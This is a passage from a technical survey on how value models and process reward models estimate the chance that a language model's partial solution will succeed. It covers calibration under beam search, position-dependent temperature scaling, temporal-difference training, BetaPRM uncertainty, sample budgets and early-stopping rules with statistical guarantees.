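Later in training, Gao and colleagues use weights to balance successes and failures. If a share μ of a problem's solutions succeed, each success gets weight 1 − μ and each failure gets weight μ, which again multiplies the odds by (1 − μ)/μ. They also add the log-odds of μ to the score inside the loss, which corrects for the problem's difficulty a second time. If we ignore the margin in their loss, a perfect learner would give a score of about 1 − μ near the start of a solution, or about 0.2 for a problem that the model solves 80% of the time.

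Without either adjustment, the reward model's accuracy fell to near chance in one experiment. In another, the trained language model averaged 15.4% on five math benchmarks without the adjustments and 16.7% with them. The scores were useful for training, but the filtering and the margin are both reasons not to read them as probabilities.

### Prefixes that survive a search

A prefix can survive beam search because it is good or because the value model overestimated it, and the search cannot distinguish these cases. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes how, in decisions generally, the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

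Suppose four candidate steps all have a true value of 0.5, and a value model scores them with independent, normal errors that have mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of four normal draws is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score averages 0.60, but the step with that score still succeeds half of the time.

| Candidates | Average winning score | Success rate of the winner |
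|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 8 | 0.64 | 50% |
| 16 | 0.68 | 50% |

Errors that the candidates share matter less, because they don't affect which one wins. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the winner of four would average 0.57.

If the true values also differ, part of the winner's advantage is real. Suppose they vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as the errors. The winner of four then has an average score of 0.65 and an average true value of 0.57.

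The true values of candidate steps have less room to differ when the steps are shorter. In on-policy solutions, the expected squared changes in V add up to at most 0.25, and the expected squared change at one step equals the variance of V among the possible next steps. The typical standard deviation among candidates is therefore at most 0.11 if a solution has twenty steps, and 0.05 if it has a hundred. If value estimates have errors of 0.1, a search over a hundred short steps would choose candidates mostly by estimation error.

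A value model that is calibrated over a large pool of prefixes may not be calibrated on the prefixes selected from it. Suppose V is 0.8 for every candidate on easy problems and 0.2 for every candidate on hard ones, and the two kinds of problem are equally common. The value model gives each candidate one of two scores, and it gives the higher one 90% of the time on easy problems and 10% on hard ones. The model is calibrated if the higher score is 0.74 and the lower is 0.26.

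Now a search keeps the highest-scoring of four candidates. The winner scores 0.74 on almost all easy problems, but also on 34% of hard ones, because only one of the four needs a lucky score. Winners that score 0.74 succeed 65% of the time and those that score 0.26 succeed 20% of the time, so the model is now overconfident at both scores. A model that used all four scores could stay calibrated, because the rejected candidates' scores help show how hard the problem is. For example, one high score and three low ones suggest a hard problem.

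It is tempting to conclude that a search with too many candidates will make worse choices. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, argue for this using a model with one correct candidate among n. The correct candidate's true quality is higher by Δ, and all scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. They predict that search stops helping beyond

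$$\hat n=1+\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

candidates, or about eight if Δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1.

The overestimate is real, but these assumptions don't imply that it harms search. The correct candidate is still more likely than any particular wrong one to get the highest score, so choosing by score beats choosing at random from the same candidates. Search would do worse than random choice only if there were another problem, such as scores that are systematically higher for wrong steps.

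The experiment compared scores based on the language model's own token probabilities with scores from a process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd data, using 5,975 questions from ten subjects. At width 4, each of four partial solutions gets four continuations, and the search keeps the best four of the sixteen. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Language model | Token probabilities, width 1 | Width 4 | Reward model, width 1 | Width 4 |
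|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

The reward model was clearly the better guide. It is less certain whether search with token probabilities did harm, because the standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. Dalal and colleagues didn't measure Δ or σ, so the results agree with their general picture but don't test the formula. They measured accuracy, which isn't enough to determine calibration on the kept prefixes.

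In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) study the effect of selection over many steps. They call a prefix viable if some continuation leads to the correct answer, and prove that the risk of losing every viable prefix compounds with depth. If the risk is at least 2% at each step, a 30-step search will fail this way at least 45% of the time. This definition of viability suits a completer that can't recover from errors. If the completer can recover, nearly every prefix is viable, and the relevant measure is how much V the search loses.

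Joo and Klabjan also assume that a value model's errors shrink as a solution proceeds. In the critics that Kazemnejad and colleagues and Wang and colleagues measured, errors grew instead, so selection could inflate late scores more than early ones. Similar prefixes probably share errors, so Joo and Klabjan propose keeping high-scoring prefixes that differ from one another.

To measure calibration for search, an evaluator should run the search, collect the prefixes it keeps at each step, and sample ordinary rollouts from them. The search's own final answer would be the wrong label for V, because selection at later steps affects it.

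### One position from each game

Training on every prefix of a solution raises a different problem, because successive prefixes differ only slightly and share the same outcome. "Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search" (2016) describes a similar problem in training the value network of the Go program AlphaGo, which predicted the winner of a game from the position on the board. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and have the same winner.

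Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained the value network on complete games between strong human players. It memorized the outcomes of those games and predicted the outcomes of new ones much less accurately. They then had the program play against itself and trained the network on one position from each game.

| Training data | Positions | Games | Squared error in training | Squared error on test positions |
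|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games, every position | 29.4 million | 160,000 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Self-play, one position per game | 30 million | 30 million | 0.226 | 0.234 |

The paper codes outcomes as +1 and −1, so these errors aren't comparable with Brier scores. The two test sets also differ, since one contains human games and the other self-play.

The gap between training and test error nearly vanished, but using one position per game may not be the main reason. The second data set has about as many positions as the first but nearly 190 times as many independent outcomes. Taking one position from each of the 160,000 human games would have left only 160,000 examples, and the network might have done no better. A cleaner test would use the same number of positions from the same kind of game and vary only how many come from each game.

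For text, the choice of prefixes affects how well a value model learns, but not what it should learn at any given prefix, because the average outcome there is V either way. A model that memorizes how training solutions end can give confident estimates from their first lines. If that confidence carries over to new problems, it will do the most harm where the outcome is still open. Collecting more problems and solutions addresses this, whereas discarding prefixes from a fixed set of solutions only shrinks the data. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero avoided overfitting in another way, by using a single network for moves and values with a low weight on the value error.

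Silver and colleagues also plotted the value network's error by stage of the game, from about move 15 to beyond move 285. On positions from human games, they compared the network with the average result of 100 rollouts under each of four policies for choosing moves. The network was consistently more accurate than rollouts with the fast, weak policy, and it came close to the accuracy of rollouts with the strongest policy while using 15,000 times less computation. The paper shows these errors only as curves and doesn't separate calibration error from remaining uncertainty about the outcome. Since outcomes become easier to predict as a game goes on, comparing methods at the same stage is more informative than looking at the slope of any one curve.

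### Inserted errors and first errors

AlphaGo's training positions were edited prefixes, too. For each game, Silver and colleagues picked a move number at random and let a network that imitates human players play up to that point. The program then made one random legal move, and a stronger network played both sides to the end. Only the position just after the random move went into the data. Its label, the result of the game, was an unbiased estimate of the stronger network's chance of winning, because that network had played on from the edited position.

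If someone changes a step in a correct solution, the original ending is no longer a valid label, so the completer has to continue from the changed text to produce a new one.

In the fraction problem from the first section, V was 0.98 after the correct third step and 0.6 after the wrong one. If the model makes this mistake 5% of the time, a value model that never detects it could output 0.96 for both versions and be calibrated on the model's own solutions. In a test set where half of the prefixes contain the mistake, the success rate is 79%, so the same value model overestimates by 0.17. The test set is useful for checking whether the value model detects mistakes, but the error of 0.17 is a poor measure of calibration in ordinary use.

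Inserted errors can also cause larger drops in V than a model's own errors. If the model was likely to make a mistake, most of the drop happens before the mistake appears. But an editor can insert a mistake that the model would almost never make, and V may then fall from 0.98 to nearly zero at one token. The editor also chooses where to insert the mistake, so a plot of error by position will partly reflect those choices.

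Datasets in which people mark the first error also change the mix of prefixes. Jia and colleagues point out that after an error, it becomes hard to define whether individual steps are correct. If a dataset leaves out everything after the first error, its later prefixes come increasingly from solutions that are going well. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each step has a 10% chance of a fatal error, and the dataset stops at the error. The average V rises from 0.35 after the first step to 0.90 after the tenth, although it would stay at 0.35 if every solution continued to the end. The exact values remain calibrated on these prefixes, but a predictor that always gives the base rate of 0.35 looks far too pessimistic by the last step.

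Tree search also changes the mix of prefixes. A tree that branches most where rollouts disagree will collect many open prefixes, with V near 0.5, and few settled ones, with V near 0 or 1. Suppose a value model has an average squared error of 0.02 on settled prefixes and 0.15 on open ones. If 70% of late prefixes are settled in ordinary solutions but only 20% are settled in the tree, the model's average squared error on late prefixes is about 0.06 in ordinary solutions and 0.12 in the tree.

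### What three datasets can answer

The table compares three datasets or methods that researchers often use for process reward models.

| Name | How prefixes get labels | Question it can answer | What calibration would still require |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | People mark the first error, if there is one | Can a model find the first wrong step? | Rollouts from each prefix |
| Math-Shepherd | Rollouts from every step, reduced to a hard label | Did any rollout from this step succeed? | The number of successful rollouts |
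| OmegaPRM | Rollouts in a search tree, kept as a soft label | How often did the completer succeed from this prefix? | Weights that restore the ordinary mix of prefixes |

ProcessBench reports the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on flawless ones. The score therefore doesn't depend on the proportion of each in the set, which is convenient for comparing error detectors but hides the base rate.

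Results from Jia and colleagues suggest that this score can be a very poor fit for a model that learned success probabilities. They trained the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on several kinds of labels and tested it on the four parts of ProcessBench, which range from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH).

| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
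|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 59.2 | 31.1 | 12.7 | 8.1 |
| OmegaPRM | 44.8 | 37.1 | 22.9 | 18.4 |

A harmonic mean is never lower than the smaller of its two parts, so the score of 8.1 means that the model was right on at most 8.1% of the flawed solutions or at most 8.1% of the flawless ones. A poorly placed cutoff could cause this. On a very hard problem, the completer may have only a 5% chance of success after a correct first step, and a model that has learned this will give the step a low score. A fixed cutoff then marks the step as an error, even though the forecast was accurate. The published scores can't confirm this explanation because they combine the two accuracies.

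Rollouts from ProcessBench's own prefixes could test whether the low scores on olympiad problems are correct forecasts. An evaluator would run the completer from just before and just after the marked error in each flawed solution, and from every step in each flawless solution. If V is already low before the error on olympiad problems, the low scores are at least partly correct. The same rollouts would also measure how much a first error at each position lowers the chance of success.

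## Can value estimates be corrected position by position, and which decisions benefit?

Developers usually correct miscalibrated scores with a map, a function that replaces each score with a better-calibrated probability. They fit the map on problems with known outcomes, without changing the value model. *Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds of every score by a constant T, which moves scores toward 0.5 if T is above 1 and away from 0.5 if T is below 1. *Isotonic regression* can fit any map that never decreases.

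A single map cannot undo errors that change sign with position, because its only input is the score. In the earlier example of errors that cancel, prefixes with a score of 0.7 succeed 60% of the time early in a solution and 80% of the time late. If a map replaces 0.7 with g, the average squared calibration error on equal numbers of early and late prefixes is

$$\tfrac12(g-0.6)^2+\tfrac12(g-0.8)^2=(g-0.7)^2+0.01.$$

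The best choice is g = 0.7, which changes nothing. A more flexible map would do no better, because it would still give both groups the same number.

### One map for each position

Leathart and Polaczuk fit a separate map at each position:

1. Take sequences that the classifier did not see in training and cut them at various points.
2. Group the pieces by length.
3. For each length, find the temperature that gives the lowest log loss.
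4. When a new partial sequence arrives, use the temperature for its length.

In the example, using a separate temperature for each position calibrates both. A temperature of 2.1 at the early position turns scores of 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.6 and 0.4, and a temperature of 0.61 at the late position turns the same scores into 0.8 and 0.2.

Text can have thousands of possible lengths, so for text they fit a smooth curve instead. They multiply the log-odds by

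$$g(t)=\gamma-\alpha e^{-\beta t-s},$$

where t is the length as a fraction of the longest sequence in the calibration set. The multiplier starts at one value and levels off at γ. They tested this on film and food reviews cut at random points, with three classifiers that judged whether the full review was positive. The table gives the ECE for each.

| Reviews | Classifier | Uncorrected | One temperature | Temperature by length |
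|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Word averaging | 0.107 | 0.110 | 0.034 |
| | Recurrent network | 0.076 | 0.089 | 0.072 |
| | BERT | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.085 |
| Food | Word averaging | 0.048 | 0.152 | 0.037 |
| | Recurrent network | 0.039 | 0.047 | 0.038 |
| | BERT | 0.172 | 0.157 | 0.162 |

A single temperature raised the ECE in five of the six cases, even though it usually lowered the log loss. It typically fit one length well and shorter and longer reviews less well. Correcting by length helped most with the word-averaging classifier, which has no information about length and was often overconfident on short fragments. The recurrent network had already learned to make less confident predictions early in a review, and its gains from the correction were small compared with the variation between runs. A value model that already accounts for position would probably gain little too.

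Value models would need a slightly different correction. Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't lower a score from above 0.5 to below it. This is a serious limitation for AIME problems, which R1-Qwen-7B usually failed even though the process reward model that Park and colleagues tested gave its prefixes an average score above 0.5. Adding a constant to the log-odds at each position, as Platt scaling does, removes the limitation.

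Each map also needs enough data at its position. In the invented results table in the measurement section, only 45 problems remained at 4,000 tokens, with a success rate of 25%. If most rollouts on the same problem agree, that success rate has a standard error of about 0.06, which is larger than the ECE of 0.05 the map would correct. Fitting a smooth curve across positions helps because each map then also uses data from nearby positions.

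Even a perfect map removes only the calibration error, which was the smaller part of the invented model's error at 100 tokens. In an extreme case, the confidence scores that Zhao measured were almost identical at the first step, so a temperature fitted there would turn them all into roughly the average success rate. The ECE would be close to zero, but the forecasts would hardly distinguish between solutions.

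### Training each prediction on the next

Another approach is to change how the value model learns. Outcome training uses the final result as the target at every prefix. *Temporal-difference* training uses the model's own prediction at the next position as the target, and uses the result only at the end. For a solution with T positions and outcome y, the loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(f(h_t)-f^-(h_{t+1})\big)^2+\big(f(h_T)-y\big)^2,$$

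where f⁻ is a copy of the model that stays fixed for a while and then catches up, so that the targets don't shift with every update.

This works because of the martingale property. If the next prediction is correct, its average is the value of the current prefix, and it varies less than the outcome. In the earlier example, where V starts at 0.3 and moves to 0.6 or 0, both targets average 0.3 at the start, but the variance is 0.21 for the outcome and 0.09 for the next prediction.

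The drawback is that errors spread backward. If the model estimates 0.8 for the prefixes whose true value is 0.6, it will learn a value of 0.4 for the start instead of 0.3. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) describes the same trade-off in training language models. One-step temporal-difference estimates have the least variance and the most bias, while estimates from final outcomes are unbiased but noisier. The parameter λ sets a compromise between them.

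Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested their version, TDQC, on robot policies, the models that choose a robot's actions. They trained small networks to predict success from the policy's action probabilities or from its hidden states. The table gives Brier scores on tasks left out of training, with the score for outcome training before each arrow and the score for TDQC after it. The constant column is calculated from each policy's overall success rate, so a constant taken from the training tasks would do slightly worse.

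| Policy and benchmark | Constant | Action probabilities, recurrent | Hidden states, recurrent | Hidden states, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO (simulated) | 0.250 | 0.206 → 0.197 | 0.255 → 0.218 | 0.231 → 0.229 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX (real) | 0.248 | 0.344 → 0.192 | 0.213 → 0.153 | 0.164 → 0.169 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.085 | 0.152 → 0.107 | 0.162 → 0.100 | 0.158 → 0.131 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.240 | 0.158 → 0.141 | 0.148 → 0.163 | 0.162 → 0.150 |
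| π0-FAST, Franka (real) | 0.250 | 0.243 → 0.228 | 0.288 → 0.215 | 0.248 → 0.229 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.146 | – | 0.172 → 0.097 | 0.137 → 0.128 |

TDQC lowered the score in 15 of these 17 comparisons, and in 13 of 17 on tasks that the networks had trained on. Most of this advantage came late in an attempt, as the earlier comparison by stage showed. Seven of the outcome-trained predictors did worse than the constant, compared with three of the TDQC-trained predictors.

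Five of the six losses came from the network without memory, which takes only the current hidden state as input. That makes sense if the hidden state lacks some information from earlier steps, because the next prediction then lacks it too and is a biased target.

All three TDQC predictors that did worse than the constant were for UniVLA, which succeeds about 90% of the time. The paper describes weighting successes and failures equally in training, which distorts calibration in the same way as balancing a data set. With equal weights, a predictor with no information about the attempt would output 0.5 and have a Brier score of 0.25. The weighting affects both kinds of training, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

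Some of TDQC's advantage on the Brier score could come from a difference in tuning. For the networks that read hidden states, the researchers chose the settings of the outcome-trained versions by AUROC and those of the TDQC versions by Brier score. The losses also differed, with log loss for outcome training and squared error for TDQC.

The learned predictors did not transfer to new environments. One trained on OpenVLA in LIBERO had a Brier score of 0.413 on WidowX, much worse than a constant prediction.

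There is little comparable evidence for language reasoning, which Francis-Meretzki and colleagues leave to future work. *TDRM* (2025) applies temporal-difference training to a process reward model for language, but its reward depends on reasoning length as well as correctness, so its target isn't the probability of success. The TPPO critic from the section on learned value models improved on a standard critic while still training on final outcomes.

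This method may also help less with text. The robot predictors learned from 210 to 450 attempts, and new attempts on a real robot are slow. A language model can restart from any prefix, and averaging sixteen fresh rollouts cuts the variance of the target by a factor of sixteen without adding bias. A fair test would give this method and fresh rollouts the same compute and compare their Brier scores at each token count.

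### A probability and how far to trust it

BetaPRM, the process reward model that Li and colleagues trained on counts of successful rollouts, outputs two numbers for each prefix. One is a success probability μ, and the other is a concentration κ, which expresses how precise the model takes μ to be. Together they describe a beta distribution over the prefix's true value, with mean μ and standard deviation

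$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

When μ = 0.5, a concentration of 99 gives a standard deviation of 0.05, and a concentration of 2 makes every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

The training loss is the negative log of the probability that this distribution gives to the observed count, K successes in N rollouts. With sixteen rollouts, the flat distribution gives each count from 0 to 16 a probability of 1/17, or 0.059. A distribution concentrated entirely at V = 0.5 gives eight successes a probability of 0.196 and sixteen successes a probability of 1 in 65,536. High concentration therefore reduces the loss when μ is accurate and raises it sharply when μ is wrong. Learning the concentration requires at least two rollouts per prefix, because with one rollout the probability of success is μ whatever the concentration.

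A second term in the loss multiplies κ by the gap between μ and K/N. Even a perfect μ differs from K/N by chance, by about 0.1 on average at V = 0.5 with sixteen rollouts. The term pushes κ down even when μ is correct, so κ may understate how reliable the estimates are. But the term seems useful for choosing solutions, because removing it lowered accuracy by about one point on average in one test.

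Li and colleagues used BetaPRM to train four models on math problems with images, then had each model pick the best of sixteen solutions. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with standard training on the same data. BetaPRM's selection rule subtracts a penalty for uncertain steps, so the gain reflects the use of κ as well as any improvement in μ. The models' ability to detect wrong steps hardly changed.

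They also used κ to decide how much to compute. Their method starts with a few solutions and stops if the pessimistic score of the best one is higher than the optimistic score of every other. Otherwise it takes another promising solution, cuts it at a weak or uncertain step and samples new continuations from there. Compared with always sampling sixteen solutions, this used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points.

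Replacing the learned uncertainty with √(μ(1 − μ)) from a standard reward model lowered accuracy on every benchmark and raised token use in seven of eight cases. This substitute measures uncertainty in the outcome rather than in the estimate. A prefix with V = 0.5 has an uncertain outcome even if there is no uncertainty in the estimate of V.

These experiments test choices between solutions, which can be good even if the probabilities aren't calibrated. An evaluator could check κ directly by grouping prefixes at the same position with similar μ and κ, then using rollouts to test whether the prefixes' true values vary as much as σ predicts.

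### How many samples to draw

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. To get at least one success with probability C, we need 1 − (1 − p)^N ≥ C, or

$$N\ge\frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

Park and colleagues use this formula with C = 0.99.

| Success probability | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
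| Samples needed | 228 | 90 | 44 | 21 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

An overestimate can lead to too few samples. If a value model outputs 0.9 when the true value is 0.2, the formula gives 2 samples instead of 21, and two samples include a success only 36% of the time. Outputting 0.2 when the true value is 0.9 wastes 19 samples. ECE gives errors of the same size equal weight, but errors near zero change the number of samples most. The difference between 0.02 and 0.05 is 138 samples, while 0.50 and 0.53 require the same number.

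Even a calibrated estimate can lead to too few samples. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to two equally common prefixes with true values of 0.9 and 0.1. If both true values were 0.5, seven samples would give a 99% chance of at least one success. Instead, the chance is nearly 100% from the better prefix but only 52% from the worse one, for an average of 76%. This is why Park and colleagues use the refitted model's 10% quantile. If the true value exceeds that quantile 90% of the time, the chance of at least one success is at least 0.99 × 0.9, or 89%. This bound assumes no cap on the number of samples, and the correct solution must still be identified among them.

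They first set the budget from the question alone, with a maximum of 64 samples, and used the original reward model to choose among the solutions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500.

| Language model | One attempt | 64 samples | Budget from original scores | Budget from refitted scores | Average samples after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6 | 47.6 | 22.8 | 46.2 | 41 |
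| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6 | 64.4 | 46.7 | 62.2 | 23 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7 | 76.6 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 16 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9 | 85.4 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 15 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3 | 82.4 | 67.3 | 80.4 | 22 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6 | 86.4 | 75.7 | 85.7 | 20 |

With the original scores, questions got an average of only 1.04 samples each, so accuracy was no better than with one attempt. A question gets a budget of one sample only if its score is at least 0.99. Scores were probably this high because this reward model learned to find wrong steps, and a bare question contains none. Refitting recovered most of the benefit of 64 samples with between a quarter and two thirds of the compute.

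On AIME, the refitted model used 91% to 100% of the maximum, so it saved very little. Accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others, which is unsurprising with 60 problems and a single run of the 64-sample method.

A smaller fixed budget might have saved nearly as much on MATH500. Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with a reward model trained on Math-Shepherd data. Before refitting, its scores led to an average of 5.5 samples per question. With that budget, Qwen-2.5-7B got 84.4% right, compared with 83.5% with the refitted model's 6.7 samples and 84.6% with 64 samples. Refitting raised the weakest language model's accuracy from 32.1% to 36.3%, but required 41 samples per question.

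They also adjusted the budget during beam search, by varying either how many partial solutions to keep or how many continuations to sample from each. To save time, they ran the search only at every fifth step and ran each experiment once. All of these runs used the refitted model, so they don't show how much refitting contributed.

On MATH500, adaptive search used 33% to 99% of the full search's budget. For the four Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, accuracy changed by about two points at most. For R1-Llama-8B, it rose from 70% to 83% or 85%, depending on the version. With another reward model, ReasonEval-7B, the same language model solved 35% of 100 problems with full search and 79% or 83% with adaptive search. A single attempt succeeds about two thirds of the time, so full search lowered accuracy, and any method that searched less might have helped.

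On AIME, the refitted model may have overestimated the prefixes that beam search kept. For R1-Qwen-7B, it set the budget at 96% of the maximum when given only the question, but at 36% to 45% during beam search, although most of the final answers were still wrong. The steps may have contained real evidence of success, but the model had been trained on ordinary prefixes rather than ones selected by a search.

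### Which decisions need a probability

Many uses of a value model depend only on the order of its scores. If beam search compares partial solutions after the same number of steps, applying any increasing function to their scores doesn't change which ones it keeps. Park and colleagues make this point, and their original reward model evaluated finished solutions well despite being poorly calibrated.

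| Decision | What the estimates have to get right |
|---|---|
| Choose among candidates at the same position | Their order |
| Choose among partial solutions of different lengths | Their order after correcting for position |
| Set the number of samples | The probability, especially when it is low |
| Give up, abstain or hand over to a stronger model | The probability near the cutoff |

Correcting by position can change how prefixes of different lengths rank against each other. With the two temperatures from the start of this section, an early prefix with a score of 0.70 becomes 0.60 and a late one with a score of 0.65 becomes 0.73. A search that extends the highest-scoring prefix, whatever its length, would then extend the late one instead of the early one.

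Francis-Meretzki and colleagues used their predictor to choose among ten possible actions at each moment. This raised the simulated robot's success rate by 13 points to 55%, compared with 50% for an outcome-trained predictor. They then ran this search only when the predicted chance of failure was above a cutoff, which saved almost half of the extra computation but lowered success slightly.

A developer can use trial and error on problems with known answers to choose a cutoff score below which to give up, without turning scores into probabilities. The cutoff may have to differ by position. Using a cutoff that varies by position is equivalent to correcting the scores at each position and using a single cutoff.

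Repeated checks cause trouble even when the scores are calibrated at every position. Suppose half of all solutions will succeed, each solution's outcome is fixed from the start, and a value model scores each solution at ten positions. The model gives 0.9 to solutions that will succeed and 0.1 to those that will fail, but swaps the two scores 10% of the time, independently at each position. Exactly 10% of the prefixes scored 0.1 then succeed.

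In the example, if a rule gives up at the first score of 0.1, 39% of the solutions it abandons would have succeeded, not the 10% that the score suggests. A solution that will succeed survives all ten checks only 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time. With the exact values of V, at most 10% of the solutions abandoned at V ≤ 0.1 would have succeeded, however often the rule checked. The example's scores don't guarantee this limit because each one ignores those before it. Two scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 should combine to give 0.9.

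*E-valuator* (2025) addresses this problem for AI agents, which take many actions per task. It collects scores and outcomes from a small set of past runs, then treats a new run's scores so far as evidence in a statistical test that remains valid after every action. The test limits the *false alarm rate*, the share of successful runs that it flags as failing. On six data sets, it controlled this rate better than cutoffs on raw or calibrated scores.

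An agent can also estimate its own chance of success at each step. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that a pooled score for these estimates mixes the agent's foresight with the effects of task difficulty and step count. A rule for stopping agents should therefore have to beat one that uses only the step count.

### Stopping early with a guarantee

Much recent work on stopping concerns reasoning models that keep reasoning after they have found the answer. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the general mechanism. At certain checkpoints, a method computes a signal from the reasoning so far, such as the model's confidence in a trial answer. If the signal meets a stopping rule, the method inserts a marker that ends the reasoning, and the model answers.

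In one example from *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) asked Qwen3-32B for Allen's age in ten years, given the ratio and sum of two people's ages. They requested a trial answer after 0, 128, 256, 384 and 512 tokens, and the model answered 99, 99, 112, 119 and 109. The last answer is correct, and the model wrote more than 500 further tokens without changing it.

V alone isn't enough to decide when to stop reasoning. It estimates the chance of success if the model continues, but the decision depends on how much lower that chance would be if the model answered now. At 256 tokens, V may already have been high even though an immediate answer was wrong. Dong and colleagues therefore train a classifier to predict whether stopping would make the model miss a question that it would get right with full reasoning.

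They limit the share of all questions lost in this way, for example to 5%. To certify a rule, they test it on separate questions with known answers and accept it only if it loses few enough to give a chosen level of confidence that the true loss rate is no higher than the limit. This takes a fair amount of data. By a binomial calculation, a rule tested on 99 questions can lose at most one if they want 95% confidence that its true loss rate is below 5%.

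The simplest alternative to the classifier cuts off every question at the same number of tokens. Over 15 combinations of model and benchmark, this fixed cutoff saved 20.5% of tokens on average and the classifier saved 22.7%, so a rule that uses only position achieved most of the average saving. But for Qwen3-32B, the classifier saved 17 percentage points more than the fixed cutoff on GSM8K and 14 points less on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. In 8 of the 15 combinations, the better method changed as the permitted loss rose from 5% to 20%.

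Giving up on hopeless problems is a separate decision, and V is the right quantity for it. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses two cutoffs. The model answers when its confidence rises above the upper cutoff and gives up when its confidence falls below the lower one. The lower cutoff changes with the reasoning step, so the model continues only if its confidence grows on schedule. Given a tolerated error rate and a set of problems with known answers, the procedure chooses the cutoffs that waste the least computation.

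*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) describes a method that needs no labeled problems. The method keeps one running total of evidence that the model's confidence signal has changed and another of evidence for giving up. If there is no real change, each total has less than a chosen probability of ever crossing its limit. A model that becomes steadily more confident in a wrong answer can still pass this test.

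The guarantees therefore cover different things. The table includes Francis-Meretzki and colleagues' guarantee for robots, which is based on a cutoff that varies over time.

| Source | What the method limits | Labeled examples needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Questions lost by stopping that full reasoning would get right | Yes |
| Wang, Suresh and colleagues | Wrong answers given with confidence, and solvable problems abandoned | Yes |
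| *E-valuator* | Successful agent runs flagged as failing | Yes |
| Francis-Meretzki and colleagues | Successful robot attempts stopped at any time | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | False alarms about a change in the confidence signal | No |

The guarantees that rely on labeled examples hold only if new problems resemble those examples. Dong and colleagues calibrated rules on one benchmark and applied them to another. The rules lost more than the permitted 5% of questions in 18 of 44 pairs. Recalibrating on the new benchmark brought losses below 5% in every pair.
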